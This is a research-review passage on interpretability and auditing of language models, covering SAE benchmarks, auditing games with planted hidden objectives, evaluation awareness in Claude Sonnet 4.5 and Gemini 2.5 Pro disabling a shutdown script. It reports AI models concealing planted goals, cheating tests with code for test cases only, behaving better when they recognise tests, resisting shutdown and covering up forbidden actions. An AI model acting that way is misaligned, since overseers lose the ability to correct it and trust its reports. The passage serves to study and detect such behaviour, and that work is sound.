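Checking pure sequences takes about four million times less computation than trying every input. The guarantee is weaker because the proof must assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. That assumption makes the guarantee a strict test of the explanation. Across 151 trained models, proofs of the same length tended to give stronger guarantees when the simplified account of attention was more accurate. A proof's success, unlike an intervention's, cannot depend on the researcher happening to choose a favourable example.

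However, these guarantees are for average accuracy. With a guarantee of 95.3%, the model could still be wrong on up to about 790,000 of the 17 million inputs, while a certificate against deliberate harm cannot allow any exceptions. Deception also lacks the exact definition that "the largest number" has.

Gross and colleagues identify small errors without known structure as a key obstacle to larger proofs. Such errors may largely cancel out in practice, but a proof has to allow for the worst possible combination unless someone can rule it out. When they simplified several of the model's matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why the errors don't build up.

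The early proofs also had to be written by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to generate them from a crosscoder, a dictionary whose latents describe several layers at once. The error bound at each layer is

new bound = K × previous bound + error added at this layer

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the bound after 40 layers is about 11 billion. The method gave meaningful bounds for single MLP layers, but none for a whole model, even one with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories.

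Some of this error arises because several latents affect the same neuron. In ordinary crosscoders, the strongest latent supplied about 30% of a neuron's input on average. An extra penalty in training raised this to 80%, while reconstruction loss rose by about 20%. Researchers can therefore train dictionaries that make proofs easier, but not yet easy enough to prove something about a whole language model.

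Other recent work proves narrower claims about larger models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that certain attention patterns in a pretrained transformer persist under any sufficiently small change to one particular input. This covers more inputs than a single attribution graph does, but most prompts are not small variations on one that somebody has studied.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) uses an automatic solver to check small circuits over a stated set of inputs, including circuits that choose closing quotation marks and brackets. At the scale of GPT-2, Somani altered a trained model by removing layer normalisation (the rescaling of vectors before each step) and replacing attention heads with short programs. The solver then verified a quotation-mark circuit with only three connections, but this circuit belonged to the altered model. The extracted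 bracket circuit matched exactly only when it included all 144 attention heads.

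## Comparison with simpler methods and DeepMind's 2025 decision

Nobody knows a model's true features, so nobody can check an SAE's dictionary against them directly. In 2024 and 2025, several groups instead compared SAEs with simpler methods on tasks that people care about for reasons unrelated to interpretability. A dictionary that captures the model's true features ought to help with some of these tasks, or at least come close to the simpler method while working differently.

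The best-known test came from Google DeepMind's interpretability team in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues doubted that SAEs had found a model's true concepts, and were unsure whether such concepts exist. But an approximate account of a model might still reveal that it was only pretending to be well behaved. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to be good enough to reveal this, they should already make possible something that was difficult before.

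### Detecting harmful requests

The task was to detect harmful intent in a user's prompt. Smith and colleagues took harmful requests from one public dataset and ordinary instructions from another. They disguised some of the harmful requests with the kind of text people use to get past a model's safeguards, and made some harmful-looking prompts innocent, for example by asking only for the text's word count. The correct answer depended on what the user wanted, whether or not the model would have refused.

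The training set had 4,046 examples, and the validation set had 1,014 similar ones. The harder test used 3,850 "out-of-distribution" examples, which came from other datasets and included disguises and innocent rewordings absent from training. A classifier that had learned a chance pattern in the training data would probably fail on these.

Smith and colleagues expected this to favour SAEs. An ordinary linear probe can put some weight on every number in an activation, which gives it many opportunities to learn accidental patterns. A sparse probe uses the values of only k latents:

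p = σ(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_k f_k + b)

If a few latents represented concepts like danger and violence, a probe restricted to them should learn fewer accidental correlations and be better at detecting harmful requests disguised in new ways.

The experiment used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The score was AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on both the training and validation examples and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution examples.

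Probes on a single latent did much worse and could not fit the training examples. Probes on small sets of latents could fit them, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the out-of-distribution examples, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Smith and colleagues describe the number of latents needed in two slightly different ways. They write in their summary that fitting the training examples took about 20, and in their detailed results that five or more largely closed the gap to the linear probe, though a small gap usually remained.

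The team suspected that the comparison was unfair because its SAEs had not been trained on the model's own replies in conversations. It continued training them on chat data, which closed about half the gap, and the best single latent then came close to the linear probe in some cases. Training new SAEs entirely on chat data worked no better. Adding the harmful and harmless prompts themselves to the SAEs' training data also made no significant difference. The results were noisy, but they suggest that adding text about a worrying subject may not improve a dictionary's coverage of it.

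### What the reconstruction left out

A sparse probe might fail only because it uses too few latents. Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's whole reconstruction, which removes that limit. If e is the reconstruction error, the activation is x = x̂ + e, and the score that a linear probe with weights w gives it splits into two parts:

w · x + b = (w · x̂ + b) + w · e

Since x̂ is a weighted sum of latent directions, the first part depends on every active latent. Training a probe on x̂ can give it new weights, but the probe cannot recover information that was only in e.

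| SAE | AUROC lost on training examples | Lost on similar test examples | Lost out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Further trained on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

With the original SAE, the out-of-distribution score fell from about 0.999 to 0.95, which means the probe would misrank about one pair in 20 instead of one in a thousand. This drop was about 27 times as large as the drop on familiar prompts, which probably contained enough other cues to make up for the missing information.

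Smith and colleagues suggest several possible reasons why the sparse probes were weak. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts imprecisely or missed some of them. It may also represent accidental cues as clearly as the real ones, in which case limiting a probe to a few latents would not stop it from relying on those cues. They guess that several of these explanations are true, and they became less sure that even an ideal SAE should outperform a linear probe. The linear probe's score also left almost no room for improvement, so an SAE could realistically do no better than tie.

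### A hundred and thirteen more tasks

A single task might simply suit SAEs badly. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained probes for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether an athlete plays basketball or whether a headline made the front page. (Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, the head of DeepMind's interpretability team, worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent.)

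Researchers who try many SAEs and report the best one can make SAEs look good by luck. To prevent this, Kantamneni and colleagues chose a method for each task as a practitioner would. They picked whichever of five ordinary methods did best on validation data and measured its score on separate test data, then repeated this with SAE probes among the options. With plenty of clean data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score was slightly lower than without SAE probes.

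They then made the tasks harder in ways that might favour interpretable latents. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one of the two answers rare, or flipped up to half of the training labels. SAE probes gave no average improvement in any of these conditions. In another experiment the test prompts differed systematically from the training prompts, and SAE probes often did worse than ordinary ones.

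For example, one latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with a score of 0.99, but the score fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. The latent did not fire on the French phrase at all, and its label, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate this. The Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet does work in several languages, but a reviewer can't tell from a label whether a given latent will.

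Researchers at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes at detecting misuse of biology, using each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of tasks on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once they gave the ordinary probes a good way to use the whole prompt too, so more than half of the apparent gain had come from a weak comparison.

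They also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs scored slightly higher, but the trend was not statistically significant, so better reconstruction at a given sparsity had not clearly produced better probes.

### Steering towards 500 concepts

A probe only detects a concept, whereas Templeton and colleagues had used latents to change what a model writes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for both tasks on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from the automatic labels of SAE latents, which could favor SAEs, but the other methods learned from up to 144 synthetic examples per concept.

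For steering, a language model gave each response three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The final score is their harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to low scores. For example, scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the final score zero.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
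|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means, a very simple method, beat SAEs at both tasks. It averages the activations on examples with the concept, subtracts the average on examples without it, and uses the result as the concept's direction.

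Bad labels seem to explain much of the SAEs' poor detection score. When Wu and colleagues used the examples to choose a latent, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They acknowledge that the automatic labels often describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts. But a classifier that only counts words scored almost as high, at 0.914, and the better-chosen latents did not improve steering.

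The linear probe was excellent at detection but worse than the SAE at steering. Its direction revealed whether a concept was present, but changing the activation along that direction was of little use for steering. A probe can therefore beat an SAE at classification without being any closer to what the model uses, so a higher classification score does not by itself show a better understanding of the model.

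Jørgensen and Hansen published *Steering LLMs?*, a partial rebuttal, in May 2026. They labelled each latent by comparing when it fired with the tags users had put on Stack Exchange posts, kept the 50 best matches, and chose a separate steering strength for each. On several of the forums, these latents steered about as well as the LoRA baseline. Prompting still did better, which is unsurprising because developers train chat models to follow instructions.

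This is good evidence that the original benchmark underrated SAEs. But Jørgensen and Hansen selected latents that matched a tag well, while Wu and colleagues sampled from existing labels. The rebuttal shows that well-chosen latents have the effects their labels suggest. It is much weaker evidence that a good latent will exist for whichever concept someone needs.

### Removing knowledge

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to make two small Gemma models forget hazardous biology. To rule out guessing, they tested each model only on multiple-choice questions that it had answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. For the older model, this left 172 of 1,273 questions.

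Setting the relevant latents to zero did not work. In one example, the model still gave the correct answer a probability above 99% after the researchers switched off a latent for evolution and natural selection. To change the answer, they had to force the latent to a negative value, which it never takes by itself. At about −20, the model gave a wrong answer a probability above 99%. Because it strongly favoured one wrong answer rather than guessing, it is unclear whether the intervention removed the knowledge or pushed the model towards a different answer. The failure at zero suggests that the model could get the answer from other parts of its activations.

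Farrell and colleagues suppressed a significant share of the answers using 10 to 20 latents. An existing method that retrains some of the model's weights suppressed about as many and did less damage to answers on unrelated subjects. The SAE method appeared to do less damage to the model's predictions on ordinary web text. But it did not change the weights, so the knowledge would still be available to anyone who ran the model without the intervention.

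### What DeepMind decided

Smith and colleagues announced that the team would deprioritise fundamental SAE research, meaning work on understanding and improving SAEs, "for the moment". They planned to study other topics, including how training changes a model, models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive, and models that reason at length before answering.

The DeepMind team called the harmful-intent experiment disheartening but not enough by itself to change course. They also cited the results on probing, steering and unlearning, and known faults of SAEs such as absorption. The few clear successes were mostly in narrow settings, such as stopping a model from writing a particular code pattern. The team argued that if SAEs were a great step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where SAEs beat simpler methods.

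The DeepMind team planned to keep SAEs as one of its tools, particularly for exploring mysterious behaviour, and did not call them useless. It wanted other researchers to continue working on SAEs, but to address their known faults and spend less effort on reconstructing activations slightly better with the same number of latents. It named Matryoshka SAEs as an encouraging example. The team thought the field had probably invested too much in SAEs.

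Smith and colleagues were also pessimistic about related methods, including transcoders. They thought these were unlikely to be a "gamechanger any time soon" and plausibly never would be. Their experiment did not test transcoders or attribution graphs, so this was a judgement rather than a measured result. Anthropic released its attribution graphs the same month. In the discussion that followed, one participant praised them as a way to generate hypotheses, partly because the work accepted that the latents need not be a true set of units.

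### Would a perfect dictionary have won?

Marks argued that the harmful-intent experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. He had never found the arguments for this general claim about classification very strong. In his view, the experiment did not test whether SAEs find a complete set of clear concepts, because even a perfect dictionary might give sparse probes that generalise no better than ordinary ones.

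A hypothetical example shows why he could be right. Suppose a model represents harmful requests only by type, with 200 equally common types, and a perfect dictionary has one latent for each. Even with this dictionary, a sparse probe with 20 latents could recognise only a tenth of the harmful requests, while a linear probe could add up all 200 directions and recognise nearly all of them.

Nanda replied that he had changed his mind because of the evidence as a whole, and that his team disagreed about how much weight this experiment deserved. He would have been happy with SAE probes that were slightly worse. He took a large gap as a sign that either the SAEs had failed to find the right concept or harmful intent was not one of the model's concepts. Either way, a safety tool that could not detect harmful intent had a problem.

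Marks's objection applies to the sparse probes, but it does not explain the loss from probing the reconstruction. A perfect dictionary would rebuild the activation exactly, so e would be zero and the probe would lose nothing. The fall of 0.048 is therefore evidence that the dictionary does not meet the first premise of a certificate, complete coverage. It adds to the earlier measurements of reconstruction error by showing that the missing part includes information about a safety-relevant concept, and that the omission hurts the probe most on unfamiliar prompts. The result comes from one layer of one model, and a better SAE might lose less.

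The comparison is much weaker evidence about whether latents are the model's own units. A commenter on DeepMind's post suggested that an SAE might correctly find the model's concept of harmful intent, but that this concept might differ slightly from the one in people's labels. A probe trained on those labels would then score higher, even though the SAE described the model better. The commenter proposed testing how well each method predicts the model's behavior, such as whether it will refuse. That test would be more relevant to a certificate, which depends on how the model's own concepts lead to its actions.

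The linear probe's success doesn't offer another route to a certificate either. Even if it had made no mistakes on the 3,850 unfamiliar prompts, its failure rate on similar prompts could still be as high as about one in 1,300, and behavioural tests have the same statistical limit. The probe also detects something in the user's request, for which researchers have thousands of labelled examples. Training a probe to detect a model's hidden intentions would require a comparable collection, which researchers don't have.

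### Finding concepts that nobody has named

The best defence of SAEs rests on the need for labelled examples. In *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) noticed that the disappointing tasks all start from a known concept, such as detecting sarcasm, adding the Golden Gate Bridge or removing biology. The successes mostly start from a question whose answer is a concept. For example, a researcher who wants to know what makes people click on a headline can search a dictionary for latents that predict clicks, without having to guess the answer first.

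Peng and colleagues think SAEs are at a natural disadvantage with known concepts, because a reconstruction contains strictly less information than the original activation. This only partly explains the losses. A latent can respond to an activation in ways that a linear probe cannot. For instance, a probe on two latents that fire at opposite ends of one direction can detect extreme values of either sign, which no single linear score can do. SAE probes could therefore outperform linear probes in principle, and they occasionally do. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and cite increasingly positive results with known concepts.

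In DeepMind's own project, SAEs helped researchers discover a flaw in their data. While looking for latents that separated harmful from harmless prompts, Smith and colleagues found that one of the best seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a classifier could score well by detecting question marks. They removed this and other formatting differences before the main experiment. The linear probe also benefited from the cleaner data, so its advantage over SAEs depended partly on work done with SAEs.

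Kantamneni and colleagues had similar successes. A latent that seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences often did not match the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. Where they differed, the sentences often did look ungrammatical, and a majority vote of three language models suggested that a quarter of the labels were wrong. Another latent distinguished human from AI writing largely by punctuation, because the AI texts in that dataset were more likely to end with a full stop.

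In both cases, the researchers later found the same faults with an ordinary probe by reading the text to which it gave its highest or most surprising scores. SAEs still have some practical advantages, though they mostly save effort. A dictionary lists many separate cues, while a probe blends them into one score, and websites such as Neuronpedia already provide labels for the latents. On the mislabelled grammar examples, the single latent also classified sentences considerably better than the ordinary probe.

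The argument for discovery justifies using SAEs to look for problems, and it fits most of the evidence well. It is less useful for certification, because someone certifying a model has to know that nothing is missing. By contrast, a few good answers are enough for someone who wants to know what makes readers click, even if the dictionary lacks others.

### Pragmatic interpretability

By September 2025 Nanda had largely given up on such completeness. In an interview with Robert Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead. On certification, *interview neel nanda on the race to read ai minds* quotes him as saying that he could not see a realistic way to understand models well enough to give the "robust guarantees" that some people want. He did think interpretability had already achieved useful things for safety and could achieve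 more.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published around the beginning of December, says the team would instead choose problems that matter for safety, measure progress on concrete tasks, and try the simplest methods first. The researchers regretted spending much of 2024 improving SAEs' reconstruction scores, because nobody knew what an SAE with a given reconstruction error could be used for. They now saw SAEs as a powerful tool for discovering the unexpected, but preferred to build a dataset when they already knew what to look for.

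*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) drew on an example from Anthropic. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour on its existing tests had fallen to 0%, apparently because the model could tell that it was being tested. Researchers found a direction for this awareness and subtracted it from the model's activations, which raised the rate to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not improve on it. The researchers had fixed a serious problem with a test while understanding very little of the model.

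In another case, DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down, and did not need to examine the model's activations. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether finishing its task or allowing the shutdown came first. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

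Some people think this approach will discourage the research that could produce deeper understanding. The essay *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if interpretability methods must compete with methods that ignore a model's internals, the methods that survive will be those that perform best on tasks, whether or not they explain anything. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* added that people can rarely foresee what a major discovery will be good for, and gave Newton and Darwin as examples. The team had partly anticipated these objections. It wrote that some tasks, such as extracting a hidden goal from a model, can test understanding directly, and that it did not want ambitious work to stop.

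The objection has some force for certification, because closing the last gaps in a dictionary might hardly affect results on the usual tasks. But no current dictionary is that close to complete. The tasks still reveal large faults that researchers would have to fix for certification anyway, such as a latent for living rooms that fails in French.

The team also continued to release SAEs for others to use. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) describes the December release as a response to a surge of work using SAEs to study how models carry out complex behaviour. The team trained SAEs and transcoders for every layer with a Matryoshka loss. For the chat versions, it continued the training on conversations, as it had recommended in March. Cross-layer transcoders, which take much more compute to train, are available only for the two smallest models. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* confirms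 that fundamental research on SAEs was still a low priority for the team.

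## Finding a planted fault versus showing that none exists

One confirmed example proves that a model has a fault, but a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the model has none unless we know the search's miss rate, the share of real faults it overlooks. The obvious way to measure the miss rate is to plant faults in models and count how many the searchers miss.

### Olah's auditing game

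This idea is older than SAEs for language models. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes a game that Olah's team at OpenAI used in 2019 to measure its progress. One researcher altered a neural network, for example so that it classified any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another had to find the change by examining the network's internals, without seeing any images it misclassified. Olah wanted methods that would catch problems reliably, without having to "get lucky". He hoped that success in the game would carry over to real safety problems.

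His case for auditing depended on the AI not actively trying to deceive the tools. An image classifier easily meets this condition, so a good score in the game shows how well the tools find faults that the model isn't trying to hide.

In *Interpretability*, a 2021 call for research proposals written for the funder Open Philanthropy, Olah argued that ordinary testing can deal with the problems people anticipate, but that auditors are needed for the rest. His example was CLIP, an OpenAI model that connects images with text. Researchers who examined its neurons found some related to religion, mental health and pregnancy, although most work on bias had focused on race and gender. The researchers could make these discoveries without examining every neuron.

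Olah also gave a fictional example of a result that would make it informative to search a model and find nothing. If researchers showed that 0.1% of a model was responsible for all its social reasoning, any deliberate attempt to mislead people would have to appear there, and auditors who searched that part thoroughly and found nothing would learn a great deal. No one has yet shown such a result. The attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku located particular mechanisms but gave no reason to think that nothing outside the graph could do the same work.

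### Four teams and one hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues played the game with a language model in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). The model's hidden objective was to exploit biases in reward models, and four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. Lindsey and colleagues later studied the same model with attribution graphs.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the planted fault. The fourth, which could only send prompts and read replies through an ordinary API, failed. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights March 25* describes a follow-up in which researchers who knew the answer compared eight techniques. Analysing the training data and analysing SAE latents worked best. Keyword searches of the data worked only for someone who already knew what to look for. Getting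 the model to write as somebody other than the assistant was also promising, and it needed no access to the model's internals. In another persona, the model can draw on the same knowledge but is less likely to conceal it.

Latents could help here because this model's latent for the biases was active whatever the conversation was about. An auditor who sees a latent about reward models firing on a request for a soup recipe has a good lead without having to guess the topic in advance.

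But the SAE was less essential than it first appeared. Marks later said that semantic search, which finds passages by meaning instead of exact wording, had been a good baseline in the game. He took this mostly as a reason to think that interpretability is less necessary than he had believed, because people can understand training data surprisingly well without it. That may not apply to many other models, because this one's training data included documents that spelled out the biases. Semantic search would find no such documents for a fault that arose from many scattered influences.

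The game shows that auditors with enough access can uncover an objective that a model has learned to conceal. It provides much less evidence about how often they would fail, because all four teams looked for the same fault in the same model.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

AuditBench covers more planted faults. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, using either 3,000 example conversations that displayed it or 40,000 fictional documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, again in two ways, which makes 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

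An automated investigator built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times per model with each tool.

| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing varied openings | 58.0% |
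| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Putting the first words of a reply in the model's mouth, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Records from Petri, an automated tester of model behaviour | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only a model's inputs and outputs. SAEs helped little on any of the four types of model. The SAE tool ran 50 general questions through the model, listed the 50 most active latents at each token, and discarded tokens whose latents had no common theme.

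The SAE latents helped in some cases. One model was sceptical about AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. On one version of this model, the investigator identified the behaviour in 1 run out of 16 by chatting and in 8 with the SAE, where it got ideas for questions from latents for AI governance and criticism of government. With two other tools in the table, it identified the behaviour in 15 runs. Another model gave Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise and treated everyone else normally, and none of the tools that use a model's internals helped there. When the investigator made that model write the user's messages, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which revealed the behaviour.

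The investigator caused some of the SAE's poor results. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that handled only the test cases. The SAE's output included a directly relevant latent, for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator, or a person, might have followed up on it. Goodfire had also already published this SAE for Llama, so it may have lacked latents for whatever the extra training added.

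A newer method may suit such investigators better, because it produces sentences instead of lists of latents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two copies of a language model together. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second has to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The training rewards accurate rebuilding and doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, but they became more informative as training went on. On an automated auditing test, investigators with this tool did better than the baselines and could succeed without seeing the target model's training data.

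AuditBench measures only the ability to find faults. Each of its models has a planted behaviour, and each run ends with ten guesses, so no run can end with a verdict that the model is clean. Models steered towards honesty often produced false confessions, which wasted the investigator's time. Because such false alarms are possible, a fault counts as proved only after someone has confirmed it in the model's behaviour.

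### What a perfect score would prove

Suppose auditors plant n faults and catch them all. If the true miss rate is p, and the faults are independent, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which a perfect score would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The same rule limits what behavioural tests can show about a failure rate.

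| Planted faults, all caught | Exact upper bound on the miss rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | no limit |
| 3 | 63% | no limit |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 14 | 19% | 21% |
| 56 | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The auditing game had one planted fault, so it belongs in the first row however many teams took part. More teams would give a better estimate of the chance that a team finds this objective, but not of the share of hidden objectives that teams can find. Similarly, each behaviour in AuditBench appears in four versions, so a tool that solved all of AuditBench would belong nearer the row for 14 than the row for 56.

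Catching 16 faults out of 16 would put the miss rate below 17%, but a single miss would raise that bound to 26%. No tool in AuditBench came close to a perfect score. To put the miss rate below one in a million, auditors would have to plant three million independent faults and catch every one.

The miss rate then determines how much an empty search should reassure anyone. If q is the chance that the model has a fault before the search, m is the miss rate, and the search never raises a false alarm, then

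chance of a fault after an empty search = qm / (qm + 1 − q)

With the best tool in AuditBench, the miss rate m is 42%. If a search with that tool found nothing, a 50% chance of a fault would fall to 30%. On the hardest quarter of the models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, so m is about 78% and the chance would fall only to 44%.

Repeating the search helps less than the average miss rate suggests, because some faults are much harder to find than others and soon account for nearly all the misses. Using only chat, the investigator identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with users who are wrong in only 17 of 64. Its average miss rate on these two behaviours is 40%. If that rate applied equally to both, ten runs would all miss a given fault about 0.01% of the time. At the actual rates, ten runs would almost never all miss the first behaviour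 but would all miss the second about 4.6% of the time, which averages to 2.3% across the two.

### Faults unlike the planted ones

All these calculations assume that the planted faults are a random sample of the faults auditors worry about. Nobody can draw such a sample, because people choose which faults to plant and how, and they can only plant faults they have thought of.

AuditBench shows that a miss rate measured on one group of models can be far off for others, even when the behaviours are the same. Across all the tools, the average success rate was 51.3% on models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, and 22.2% on models that learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. The best tool found 86.6% of the behaviours in the first group. A developer who tested it only on that group would have estimated a miss rate of about 13%,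 but the rate over the whole set was 42%. In the second group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The tools that use a model's internals followed the same pattern. On the easiest models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the stronger training against confessing, the success rate was slightly lower with these tools than with no extra tool. That training penalised what the models wrote and did not target any measurement of their internals.

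Sheshadri and colleagues also suspect that planted faults are too easy to find. Training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and readable part of its representations, whereas a fault from ordinary training might be spread more widely. They recommend testing every tool on many kinds of model, since nobody knows which kind future systems will resemble.

A model that conceals a fault differs most from the planted cases and matters most for a certificate. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* warned that developers who train a model to be transparent may get one that only looks transparent. Internal detectors in general can also become less reliable when training optimises a model against them. A good record on models nobody optimised against the detector is therefore not enough to establish the fifth premise, reliability under selection. Developers need separate evidence for a model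 that may have been selected to pass, whether by their training or by its own efforts.

### Looking inside Claude before release

Anthropic has used these methods on its own models, where nobody knows in advance which faults, if any, exist. It reports the results in system cards, the documents published with a model that describe how it was tested. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, from autumn 2025, was the first to include results from mechanistic interpretability tools.

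The main finding was that latents related to artificial or staged situations became active during testing, such as in a test where a series of emails gave Sonnet 4.5 an opportunity for blackmail. *Tim Hua's Shortform* notes that latents related to evaluations, including one for AI safety, had become active more often over the later stages of training. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that when researchers suppressed the latents, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more.

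Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests "grew more salient during training" and affected some of its behaviour even when the model did not mention the tests. With the latents suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so Anthropic did not conclude that it was secretly misaligned.

This is a good result for interpretability. Looking inside the model revealed that it had passed a behavioural test partly because it recognised the test. The result also shows the danger of relying on a search that finds nothing. Some of the rise in misbehaviour that Google DeepMind cited, from 0% to about 8%, could be a side effect of disturbing the activations, but nobody could have learned from the 0% alone that it depended on the model recognising the tests. The 8% has a similar weakness, because it comes from a model with one known kind of awareness reduced,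 and the researchers could not check for kinds they had not identified.

Later audits took a similar approach. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on Anthropic's methods, the company trained an SAE on activations from a layer about two-thirds of the way through Claude Mythos Preview. The latents included ones for strategic manipulation, avoiding suspicion, and guilt over wrongdoing. To estimate which latents mattered to a given action, researchers calculated how sensitive the output was to each one, a method related to attribution graphs but quicker. If a latent for avoiding suspicion is active while a model edits a file, and also influences the edit, investigators have something specific to follow up.

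Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. They checked the findings with independent methods. Such checks are important because a fluent, plausible description of an activation can still be wrong.

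The overall verdicts in system cards are estimates of risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, dated 30 June, puts the alignment risk at "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. This claim is much weaker than a certificate, since it does not rule out any particular kind of deception. It is also easier to defend, because it can draw on behavioural tests and on how capable the model is, and it can remain true even if the auditors missed a fault.

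### Anthropic's priorities in late 2026

The company that did most to develop both methods has since changed what it expects of them. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that its interpretability team historically focused on a long-term effort to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how they interact. SAEs and attribution graphs were both part of that effort. Over the past year, the team has turned towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards research on how models think at other levels of description.

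One reason is that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out the steps, and Lindsey cites a similar finding by OpenAI about GPT-6 Astra. This evidence strengthens an argument that one participant made for interpretability in the discussion of Google DeepMind's 2025 decision, that methods which only read a model's outputs might not always be good enough. The team has responded with white-box monitoring, which looks for signs of trouble in a model's activations while it works.

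Another reason is that models have actually misbehaved. Lindsey mentions attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what in the situation influenced it. Tools that find some things and miss others suit this work, because investigators already know that something went wrong and are looking for the cause of one event, so they don't need a complete list of features.

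The team's recent tools also rely less on dictionaries. Besides natural language autoencoders, it has developed the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts that a model represents partway through its layers as a list of tokens. Researchers compute a single matrix for each layer by averaging the model's Jacobians, its tables of sensitivities, over many positions in text. Some positions contribute mostly noise, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, group similar activations, calculate a separate average for each group, and learn how much weight to give each group. In practice this mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. Their version is better at revealing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, though they ask readers to treat the work as preliminary. The lens has no dictionary to train or label, so there is no list of latents that anyone could claim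 to have checked completely.

White-box monitoring has to meet a lower standard than certification, but it is apparently still some way from meeting it. 新浪网's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese commentary on Lindsey's update, reports that Anthropic does not consider current methods reliable enough to be a main line of defence, but finds that they can catch problems other monitoring misses.
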